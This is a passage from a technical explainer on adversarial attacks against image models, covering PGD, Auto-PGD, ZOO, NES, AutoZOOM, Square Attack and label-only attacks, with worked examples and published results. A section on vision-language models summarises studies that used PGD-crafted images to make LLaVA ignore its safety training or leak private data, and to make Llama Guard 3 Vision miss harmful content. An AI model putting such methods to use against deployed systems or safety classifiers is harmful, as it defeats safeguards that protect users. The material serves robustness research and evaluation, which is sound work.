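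FGSM would have reached the same point in a single step, because the signs of the gradient never changed. PGD has an advantage when they do change. In the earlier example of a curved loss, δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂ with a budget of 0.3, FGSM achieved a rise of only 0.15 out of a possible 0.45. PGD with α = 0.1 achieves all of it in five steps:

| Step | Perturbation | Change in loss | Signs of the gradient there |
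|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | +, + |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.09 | +, − |
| 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | +, − |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.35 | +, − |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.40 | +, − |
| 5 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.45 | +, − |

The first step moves the second feature the wrong way, and the later steps reverse that change. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so this attack needs about five times as much computation as FGSM.

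Using only the sign of the gradient discards information about which features matter most. The sign is still the best choice for a single L∞ step on a linear loss, for the reason given for FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used it because it makes the step size easier to choose. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the choice as empirical and say it makes little difference in high dimensions.

As with FGSM, a targeted version of PGD lowers the loss for the target class instead. Athalye describes this in an online article as maximising the target class's log probability inside an L∞ box.

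### Random starts and restarts

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. For an L∞ budget, this means adding a random number between −ε and ε to each feature before computing the first gradient. The starting point can affect which local maximum of the loss the search reaches.

Suppose that the loss depends on one feature, that changing this feature by δ changes the loss by 0.1δ + 2δ² − 5δ³, and that ε = 0.3. The slope is positive at the original input, so PGD starting there with small steps climbs to a peak near δ = 0.29, where the loss is 0.075 higher than at the original input. The loss is 0.285 higher at δ = −0.3, which PGD reaches from any starting point below about −0.023. A random start has a 46% chance of falling in that range, and with five random starts, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

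A restart repeats the whole search from a new random point, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the result of any run. The computation grows in proportion to the number of runs, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts needs about 2,000 forward and backward passes for each image.

The steps must also be large enough, in total, to cross the space that the budget allows. A later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes tests in which Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. No two allowed points are more than 2ε apart, so a total distance of 2.5ε is enough to reach the edge of the budget from any starting point and then move some way along it. Their training attack on CIFAR-10 took seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. A pixel that started at one end of its allowed range could therefore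 move only 14 of the 16 units to the other end.

### The L2 version

An L2 budget changes both the step and the projection. With g for the gradient, the step is

xᵗ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

and the projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε. A gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 0.1 give a step of (0.06, 0.08), so the feature with the larger derivative moves further. A perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5. If ε is 0.25, the projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2). The L∞ projection shortens only the features that have gone too far, while the L2 projection shrinks all of them in proportion. Clipping to the valid range afterwards cannot break the budget, because it only moves features closer to their original values.

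The L2 PGD attack in Torchattacks chooses its starting point by drawing a random direction and then a random length between 0 and ε. This places starting points closer to the original image than spreading them evenly through the allowed region would. With 784 pixels, more than 99.9% of the volume of an L2 ball lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so almost all evenly spread points would be close to the edge. A study that reports only "PGD with random starts" leaves out how the starting points were drawn.

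### The universality conjecture

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD gave very consistent results, although they had expected the inner maximisation to be intractable because the loss has many peaks. For five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

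The runs found more than one peak in the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On a straight line between two peaks, the loss fell towards the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have led away from them.

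From this evidence, Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only the gradients of the loss. They conjectured that no such attack would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. If the conjecture were true, a model that resisted PGD would resist every other first-order attack too. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it.

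If 100,000 runs on an image find no better peak, the chance of reaching one from a random start is probably below about 3 in 100,000 for that image. But the experiment used only ten images, and every run used the same loss and the same kind of step. The clustering shows that PGD gives similar results from different starts, but the experiment left open whether a different first-order attack would do better.

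### Training against PGD

The conjecture made PGD attractive for training. In PGD adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks with common components such as ReLU units are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues did not use restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

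Training with a weaker attack did not work at the budgets they used. They compared three ways of training the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

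The network trained on FGSM examples classified them more accurately than unaltered images, but it misclassified every PGD example. According to Mądry and colleagues, FGSM produces such a limited set of examples that the network can learn to recognise them. An evaluation using only FGSM would have ranked this network far above the one trained on PGD examples. The PGD accuracy in the bottom row was measured with 20 steps; with seven steps, as in training, it was 50.0%.

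Robustness also required larger networks. A smaller version of the CIFAR-10 network reached 43.7% accuracy under PGD after the same training, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.7% to 79.4%. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

The MNIST results were much better. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 99.2%, which FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network resisted both attacks at the same budget:

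| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The error rate rises from 6.8% with 40 steps from one start to 10.7% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. This is a large increase for an attack whose results are supposed to depend little on the starting point. The two findings are compatible because a small difference in loss can change the predicted class when an image is close to the boundary between two classes. Still, a study that runs PGD once per image can miss more than a third of the errors that the same attack would find with more steps and restarts.

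Mądry and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's logit gap and maximised it with PGD. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than with cross-entropy and a comparable number of steps. The choice of loss seemed to matter little on these two networks.

### Where the conjecture ran into trouble

One problem appeared in the paper's own MNIST network, which was trained against L∞ perturbations and also tested with L2 PGD. Even at an L2 size of 4.5, PGD found few adversarial examples, and the original version of the paper presented this as a sign of significant resistance.

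A later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* withdraws this interpretation. Perturbations of size 4.5 are large enough to change which digit a person would see, so the network is unlikely to have withstood them. An attack that used only the network's decisions, and no gradients, showed that it was much more vulnerable. PGD probably failed to reveal this because the network's first layer had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels, which led to gradient masking. The result also weakened the broader argument, because Mądry and colleagues had expected their guarantee to be even stronger against attackers without gradients, and here such an attacker did better than PGD.

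In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as two more general reasons why it can fail.

With a fixed step size, PGD can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss. Suppose the loss is highest at δ = 0.05 and PGD starts from 0 with α = 0.04. It moves to 0.04, overshoots to 0.08, returns to 0.04, and keeps alternating between the two. A much smaller step would get closer to the peak, but it might not cover enough distance to find a better one elsewhere. Croce and Hein found that the loss stopped improving after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those steps did not give better results either. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a PGD attack was.

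Cross-entropy loss can make PGD fail when a model is very confident, because the gradient of the loss is then close to zero. L∞ PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so in exact arithmetic a derivative of 10⁻³⁰ would move a pixel as far as a derivative of 10. But a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel does not move. If the correct class leads by 100 logits, the next class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent at full precision.

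A model's developer can produce such leads without changing any predictions by multiplying all the logits by a large constant. Croce and Hein reversed this effect on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Nearly every entry in the original model's gradient was zero, and 100 iterations of PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work far better without changing the model's decisions.

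Cross-entropy can also be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, the prediction is correct and the loss is 1.20. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, the prediction is wrong but the loss is 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would rank the first result above the second.

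### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. The user chooses only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and the attack reviews it at fixed checkpoints. With 100 iterations, these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of them, so the reviews become more frequent towards the end. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

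- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. In the example above, it would return to 0.04 and try steps of 0.02, then 0.01, and land on the peak at 0.05. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. This keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

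The second change is a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If the developer multiplies the logits by 100, the DLR loss stays at −0.5, while cross-entropy falls from 0.41 to practically zero and the logit gap grows from 1 to 100. The DLR loss requires a third-highest logit, so it is not defined for a classifier with only two classes.

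Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 models trained to resist L∞ perturbations, giving each attack the same number of iterations. They tried plain PGD and PGD with momentum, each with three step sizes. The table compares Auto-PGD with the version of PGD that most often did best, and gives the average robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
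|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit gap | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing only the loss lowered the average by more than four percentage points, while changing only the step rule lowered it by between 0.8 and 1.9. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where the largest possible step worked best.

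In these averages, PGD comes close to a better first-order method when both attacks maximise cross-entropy, roughly as Mądry and colleagues conjectured. But an attacker can also use the gradients of another loss, which is still a first-order attack. The conjecture's practical conclusion, that a model which resists PGD will resist all first-order attacks, therefore does not hold.

The averages also hide much larger differences between models. Wang and Zhang's 2019 CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 69.62%, so a better step rule alone would not have shown that the published figure was too high. With the DLR loss and five restarts, accuracy fell to 36.58%. A targeted version that tried nine wrong classes in turn reduced it to 29.73%. For a model by Pang and colleagues (2020), accuracy was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0%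 with the targeted DLR loss.

Across 49 models without a random component, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 21 cases, and the targeted DLR version did so in 45. Part of this difference is because the targeted version ran nine searches per image and the cross-entropy version ran one. The original evaluations also varied, though Croce and Hein say most papers had relied only on PGD or weaker versions of it such as FGSM.

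Auto-PGD reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model only slightly, from the published 47.04% to 44.75% with cross-entropy and 44.28% with the targeted DLR loss. Several defences that had reported better results turned out to be much weaker. PGD adversarial training therefore proved more reliable as a defence than PGD did as a test of other defences. This makes sense because a developer who trains against PGD does not need to make the gradients useless to an attacker, whereas many other defences did so, deliberately or by accident.

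Developers have since built considerably more robust models. In April 2026, the models ranked seventh to tenth for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, had robust accuracies of between 67.31% and 68.94%. Several of them were trained on 20 million or more synthetic images. The seventh-placed model would have scored 72.08% under the leaderboard's standard test, the AutoAttack suite, which includes Auto-PGD. A version of Auto-PGD adapted to that model's defence lowered the figure to 68.94%.

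### Vision-language models

PGD also works on models that answer questions about an image in text. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies. An untargeted attack raises the loss to make the answer worse, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a text the attacker has chosen. In both cases, the gradient passes back through the language model to the pixels, and the update is the same as for a classifier.

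Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two models with open weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They ran untargeted L∞ PGD on 500 images with questions from VQA v2, a standard set for visual question answering, and measured the share of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Budget ε | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
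|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA in this setting, because its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 percentage points, compared with 36 for LLaVA. The comparison is hard to interpret. Meta reports an accuracy of 75.2% for Llama on the full dataset, so something was probably wrong with the prompts or the image processing before any attack. At ε = 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers and LLaVA lost 10%. By that measure, Llama was less robust to perturbations small enough to be hard to see, which matter most.

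The attack was probably weak too. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA answered half of the questions correctly. Some of this may be because certain questions can be guessed without the picture, and because the scoring accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or formed part of it. But a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack cannot become less effective as ε grows. Llama's accuracy was nevertheless higher at 128/255 (37.4%) than at 4/255 (32.4%). Unless this is sampling error, which Fox and colleagues put at 3 to 4 points, the search missed more effective perturbations within its budget. It ran for 5 to 30 iterations, depending on the budget.

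Earlier attacks with specific goals had far larger effects. As Fox and colleagues recount, Bailey and colleagues (2023) used a targeted method based on PGD to make a version of LLaVA output chosen text, reveal private information, ignore its safety training or repeat false claims about an image. Their success rates exceeded 80%, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255. Chi and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. PGD with ε = 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%. The models and tasks differ, but these results suggest that the modest losses in the 2025 experiment are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

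PGD was still the standard white-box test for new defences in 2026. *PDA* (2026) presents a defence for vision-language models and tests it with PGD on question answering, image classification and captioning. The defence randomly rephrases questions and breaks them into parts, so the gradient differs between runs. The evaluation therefore adds an adaptive attack that optimises the image over many random versions of the question. Croce and Hein had handled randomised classifiers similarly, averaging 20 gradients at each step. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Yang and colleagues (2019), this version of Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy from the published 52.8% to 30.1% with cross-entropy loss and 31.9% with DLR loss.

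## How does zeroth-order optimisation attack a model without its gradients?

JSMA and PGD compute derivatives from a model's weights, whereas ZOO estimates them by changing the input slightly and recording how the model's scores change. An optimisation method is zeroth-order if it uses only the values of a function. In principle, an attacker can use estimated derivatives to run any gradient-based attack with only black-box access. Chen and colleagues based ZOO on Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack because it was one of the strongest white-box attacks at the time.

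That attack uses the model's logits and their gradients, and a black-box attacker has neither. ZOO replaces the logits with log probabilities and the gradients with estimates.

### Why the logarithm matters

An image-recognition service that returns class scores usually returns probabilities. For a targeted attack, ZOO uses the penalty

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log F(x′)ᵢ − log F(x′)ₜ , −κ )

and minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), as Carlini and Wagner do.

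Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the probability. Suppose a model has two classes whose logits differ by 10. If a change to the image reduces that difference to 9.9, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks by only about 0.00001, while the gap between their logarithms shrinks by 0.1.

The gap between the logarithms is in fact the same as the gap between the logits, because the denominator of the softmax formula cancels out:

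log Fᵢ − log Fₜ = Zᵢ − Zₜ

An attacker who sees only the exact softmax probabilities a service returns can compute the same objective as one who sees the logits. But if the service rounds the target class's probability to zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, and the attacker can't tell whether a small change to the input has helped.

### Estimating a derivative from two queries

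To estimate the derivative for feature i, ZOO queries the model with that feature slightly higher and slightly lower:

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 for feature i and 0 everywhere else, and f now stands for the whole objective. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments.

Querying on both sides of the current value gives a more accurate estimate than querying on one side. For example, the true derivative of x³ at x = 1 is 3. With h = 0.1, the two-sided formula gives (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01, while the one-sided formula gives (1.331 − 1)/0.1 = 3.31. The error of the two-sided formula is proportional to h², so a smaller h helps until rounding errors outweigh the gain. Chen and colleagues argue that an attack doesn't need very accurate estimates, since FGSM works with only the signs of the gradient.

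The same two queries, together with one query at the current input, also give an estimate of the second derivative:

ĥᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / h²

The attacker needs the extra query only once for all the features.

### Updating a few features at a time

Ordinary gradient descent estimates every derivative before it updates any feature. For a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, this takes 24,576 queries per step, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. ZOO instead uses coordinate descent, which picks some features at random, estimates their derivatives, and updates them immediately. Chen and colleagues' implementation updates 128 features per iteration, which uses a graphics processor efficiently.

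They tried two update rules. The first is Adam, an optimiser that developers commonly use to train neural networks. It keeps two running averages for each feature, one of the derivative and one of its square:

Mᵢ ← 0.9 Mᵢ + 0.1 ĝᵢ

vᵢ ← 0.999 vᵢ + 0.001 ĝᵢ²

It then changes the feature by

−η · M̂ᵢ / √v̂ᵢ, where M̂ᵢ = Mᵢ / (1 − 0.9^Tᵢ) and v̂ᵢ = vᵢ / (1 − 0.999^Tᵢ)

Here η is the step size and Tᵢ is the number of times the attack has updated feature i. Both averages start at zero, and the two divisions correct for this. A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero. On a feature's first update, M̂ᵢ equals ĝᵢ and v̂ᵢ equals ĝᵢ², so the feature moves by η whether its derivative is large or small. If the derivative later keeps changing sign, M̂ᵢ shrinks and so do the steps.

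The second rule is Newton's method, which changes the feature by −η · ĝᵢ/ĥᵢ if ĥᵢ is positive and by −η · ĝᵢ otherwise. When the second derivative is positive, the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and dividing the slope by the curvature estimates the distance to the bottom.

Adam was usually faster and produced smaller perturbations. Rounding may be part of the reason. With h = 0.0001, an error of 0.000001 in one value of the loss shifts the estimated first derivative by about 0.005 but can shift the second by 100.

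The attack must also keep pixels between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner's method writes each pixel x as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value. The derivative of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and nearly zero for a black or white one. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so the estimated derivatives vanished. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues therefore optimised the pixels directly and clipped them after each update. They kept the tanh method for CIFAR-10, where it converged faster.

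### Three ways to save queries

For large images, ZOO reduces the number of values it has to optimise. The attacker optimises a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels and enlarges it by interpolation to the size of the image, which keeps its full resolution. This leaves 3,072 values, compared with 268,203 for an image of 299 × 299 pixels. At 128 values per iteration, the attack can update every value once in about 24 iterations.

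A perturbation this coarse may not be able to fool the model. The hierarchical version of the attack therefore starts at 32 × 32 and enlarges the perturbation to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, keeping what it has already found. The early iterations can make quick progress because they optimise few values, and the later ones can add detail.

At the larger sizes, ZOO also stops choosing values uniformly at random. It divides the image into regions, finds the largest change it has made so far in each, and selects more often from regions where that change is larger. These regions tend to lie near the main object, while the corners and edges usually matter less. Chen and colleagues did not use this importance sampling at 32 × 32, where the image is small enough for the attack to search all of it.

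### Counting the queries

The paper reports iterations and running times for its attacks, from which the number of queries follows:

| Computation | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One full gradient of a 299 × 299 × 3 image | 268,203 × 2 | 536,406 |
| One iteration of ZOO | 128 × 2 | 256 |
| Untargeted ImageNet attack | 1,500 × 256 | 384,000 |
| Difficult targeted ImageNet attack | 20,000 × 256 | 5,120,000 |

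An untargeted attack therefore takes less computation than estimating a single full gradient. On the researchers' graphics card, the untargeted attack took about 20 minutes per image and the targeted attack about 260 minutes.

Attacking a commercial service would have been expensive. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for Clarifai's classifier. At that price, the untargeted attack would cost about $900 per image and the targeted one about $12,000.

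Small images did not necessarily need fewer queries, because Chen and colleagues also searched for the constant c when attacking them. On MNIST they allowed 3,000 iterations for each of up to nine values of c, or as many as 6.9 million queries per image. The attack stopped early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations, so the actual number was probably much lower.

### The original results

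On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack and with transfer from a surrogate model. They made untargeted attacks on 200 images from each dataset, and targeted attacks on 100 images towards all nine wrong classes, leaving out images that the model already misclassified. The table gives success rates, with the average L2 size of the perturbation in brackets:

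| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, white-box | 100% (1.48) | 100% (2.01) | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.38) |
| ZOO with Adam | 100% (1.50) | 98.9% (1.99) | 100% (0.20) | 96.8% (0.40) |
| ZOO with Newton's method | 100% (1.52) | 98.9% (2.06) | 100% (0.24) | 97.0% (0.54) |
| Carlini-Wagner on a surrogate | 33.3% (3.61) | 26.7% (5.27) | 25.3% (2.97) | 5.3% (5.74) |
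| FGSM on a surrogate | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

ZOO with Adam came very close to the white-box attack, as expected if the two attacks have the same objective and the estimated derivatives are good enough. It took about three times as long on MNIST and 17 times as long on CIFAR-10 for untargeted attacks.

The surrogate attacks did far worse, even though the surrogates had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might not know. But the attacks did not use equal numbers of queries. Chen and colleagues trained each surrogate from 150 images and five rounds of data augmentation, which would require a few thousand queries at most. ZOO was much more reliable than this kind of transfer attack, but the results don't show that it made better use of each query.

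For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a convolutional network, on 150 images that it classified correctly. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of them with an average L2 perturbation of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.37. To save queries, ZOO used only the 32 × 32 perturbation and fixed c at 10, so the perturbations were larger than they might have been. They did not test a surrogate here because they considered training one impractical for such a large model.

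### One difficult image

To test the techniques for saving queries, Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. Inception-v3 classified it as a bagel with 97% confidence. They set "grand piano" as the target, a class with a probability of 0.0006%, and ran the attack for 20,000 iterations. They then repeated it with one technique removed at a time:

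| Version | First success at iteration | Final L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.43 |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 |
| Without resetting Adam | 15,227 | 3.48 |
| Without enlarging the perturbation in stages | No success | – |

The full attack needed about 3.9 million queries to reach its first success. Resetting Adam clears its running averages when the attack first succeeds. Up to then, the averages mostly reflect changes that raise the target's probability. If the attack keeps them, it continues to push in that direction when it should be reducing the perturbation.

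Enlarging the perturbation in stages clearly mattered most for this image. The other differences are small and may be partly due to chance, because they come from one photograph and a search that picks features at random.

The adversarial image had a probability of just over 0.6% for "grand piano" and about 0.6% for "bagel". With κ = 0, this narrow lead was enough for the attack to succeed. A system that rejected low-confidence predictions would have rejected this one.

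### Why a small h fails on decision trees

ZOO needs no gradients, so it seems well suited to decision trees, which have no useful ones. A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds and gives the same scores to every input that reaches the same leaf. The scores therefore stay constant as a feature changes, then jump when it crosses a threshold.

Suppose a tree gives the correct class a score of 0.9 when a feature is below 0.5 and 0.2 when it is above. At 0.4, ZOO with a step of h = 0.0001 queries the tree at 0.4001 and 0.3999, gets 0.9 both times, and estimates a slope of zero. With h = 0.25, it queries at 0.65 and 0.15 and estimates a slope of (0.2 − 0.9)/0.5 = −1.4, so the attacker knows to raise the feature to lower the correct class's score. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and has ten well-separated thresholds, only about 0.2% of its possible values lie within 0.0001 of a threshold.

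In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the user sets h with the parameter *variable_h*, which defaults to 0.0001. One of the toolbox's example notebooks, *classifier scikitlearn BaggingClassifier.ipynb*, sets it to 0.25 to attack a bagging classifier, which combines models, usually decision trees, trained on different random samples of the data. Holistic AI's version of the attack, *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, has a default of 0.2.

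No single value of h suits every dataset. A step of 0.25 is large for a feature between 0 and 1 and negligible for one measured in thousands of bytes. Even with a large h, the attack tests one feature at a time, so it misses cases where two features have to change together. But if a researcher attacks a forest with the toolbox's default h, the attack may hardly change the input, and the forest will appear robust.

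The notebook's settings also allow far more queries than the defaults. With 10 features per iteration, 100 iterations and 20 values of c, the attack can use up to about 40,000 queries for each input. The defaults allow about 2,560, less than 1% of the number the original paper used for an untargeted ImageNet attack.

### Random directions

ZOO's main inefficiency is that each pair of queries provides information about only one feature. Ilyas and colleagues changed all the features at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method of optimisation without derivatives. It adds random noise u to the image, subtracts the same noise, and compares the target's probability in the two cases:

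ĝ = (1 / 2kσ) Σⱼ ( F(x + σuⱼ)ₜ − F(x − σuⱼ)ₜ ) uⱼ

The sum runs over k random directions, and σ is the size of the noise. Each difference measures the slope along one direction. Multiplying each difference by its direction and averaging the results gives the true gradient in expectation, if σ is small. The attack then uses the signs of this estimate to take PGD steps.

A single gradient estimate is very crude. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate to test 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Such an estimate is typically more than 89° from the true gradient, hardly better than a random direction. But PGD moves every pixel at each step, so even a slight excess of correct signs adds up across the image.

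Ilyas and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen targets and an L∞ budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. They estimate that it is two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier attacks based on gradient estimates, including ZOO. They did not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises the L2 size of the perturbation and their attack has a fixed L∞ budget.

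*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), co-written by several of ZOO's creators, compares its method directly with ZOO. AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's objective but estimates the gradient from one random direction at a time, using two queries per iteration instead of ZOO's 256. It searches for a perturbation with fewer dimensions than the image, then enlarges it to the image's size by interpolation or with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. After the first success, it can average over more directions to reduce the perturbation's magnitude.

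Tu and colleagues attacked 50 ImageNet images with random targets:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO with an autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM with interpolation | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM with an autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

These averages correspond to about 8,700 iterations for ZOO and 6,800 for AutoZOOM with an autoencoder, so most of the saving came from using fewer queries per iteration. AutoZOOM's perturbations were about three times as large as ZOO's when each attack first succeeded, but it also needed more than 99% fewer queries than ZOO to bring them below a fixed size. AutoZOOM still had to search for a perturbation with fewer dimensions than the image. When it searched all the pixels of an ImageNet image, it failed to find an adversarial example within 200,000 queries.

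### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, stopped estimating gradients altogether. For an L∞ budget, their attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random colour change of ε up or down in every channel. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. Set the perturbation in that square to +ε or −ε, with one random sign for each colour channel.
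3. Query the model, and keep the change only if the correct class's lead has shrunk.

The squares become smaller as the attack proceeds. On a 299 × 299 image, the first ones are about 67 pixels wide.

Squares work well because convolutional networks apply filters to small square patches of an image. A 6 × 6 square of changed pixels fully contains 16 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, while a 3 × 12 rectangle of the same area contains only 10. In a test on ResNet-50, another convolutional network, changing scattered pixels with independent signs required an average of 401 queries. Using squares reduced this to 153, and giving each square a uniform colour reduced it to 73.

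With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks on ImageNet models gave these results:

| Model | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the initial stripes were enough to fool the model on at least half of the images.

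Comparing Square Attack's 197 queries directly with ZOO's 384,000 is misleading because Square Attack stops at its first success, while ZOO goes on to reduce the perturbation. Square Attack's perturbations are also much larger. A change of 0.05 to every feature of a 299 × 299 colour image has an L2 size of about 26, compared with ZOO's average of 1.20. Even the L2 version of Square Attack had a budget of 5, and it needed an average of 1,100 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 7.1% of the images.

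### Attacks that see only the label

All of these attacks need scores. For services that return only a label, Ilyas and colleagues created a substitute score by adding random noise to many copies of an image and counting how often the target class appeared. With this substitute, their targeted attacks needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made label-only attacks much cheaper by working at the boundary between two classes, where even a small change can alter the label. Their attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the original with a lot of noise added, and then repeats the following steps:

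1. Move towards the original image by binary search until the label is about to change back.
2. Add small random perturbations to this boundary image, and record whether the model misclassifies each result.
3. Average the perturbations, counting those that cause an error as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly away from the correct class.
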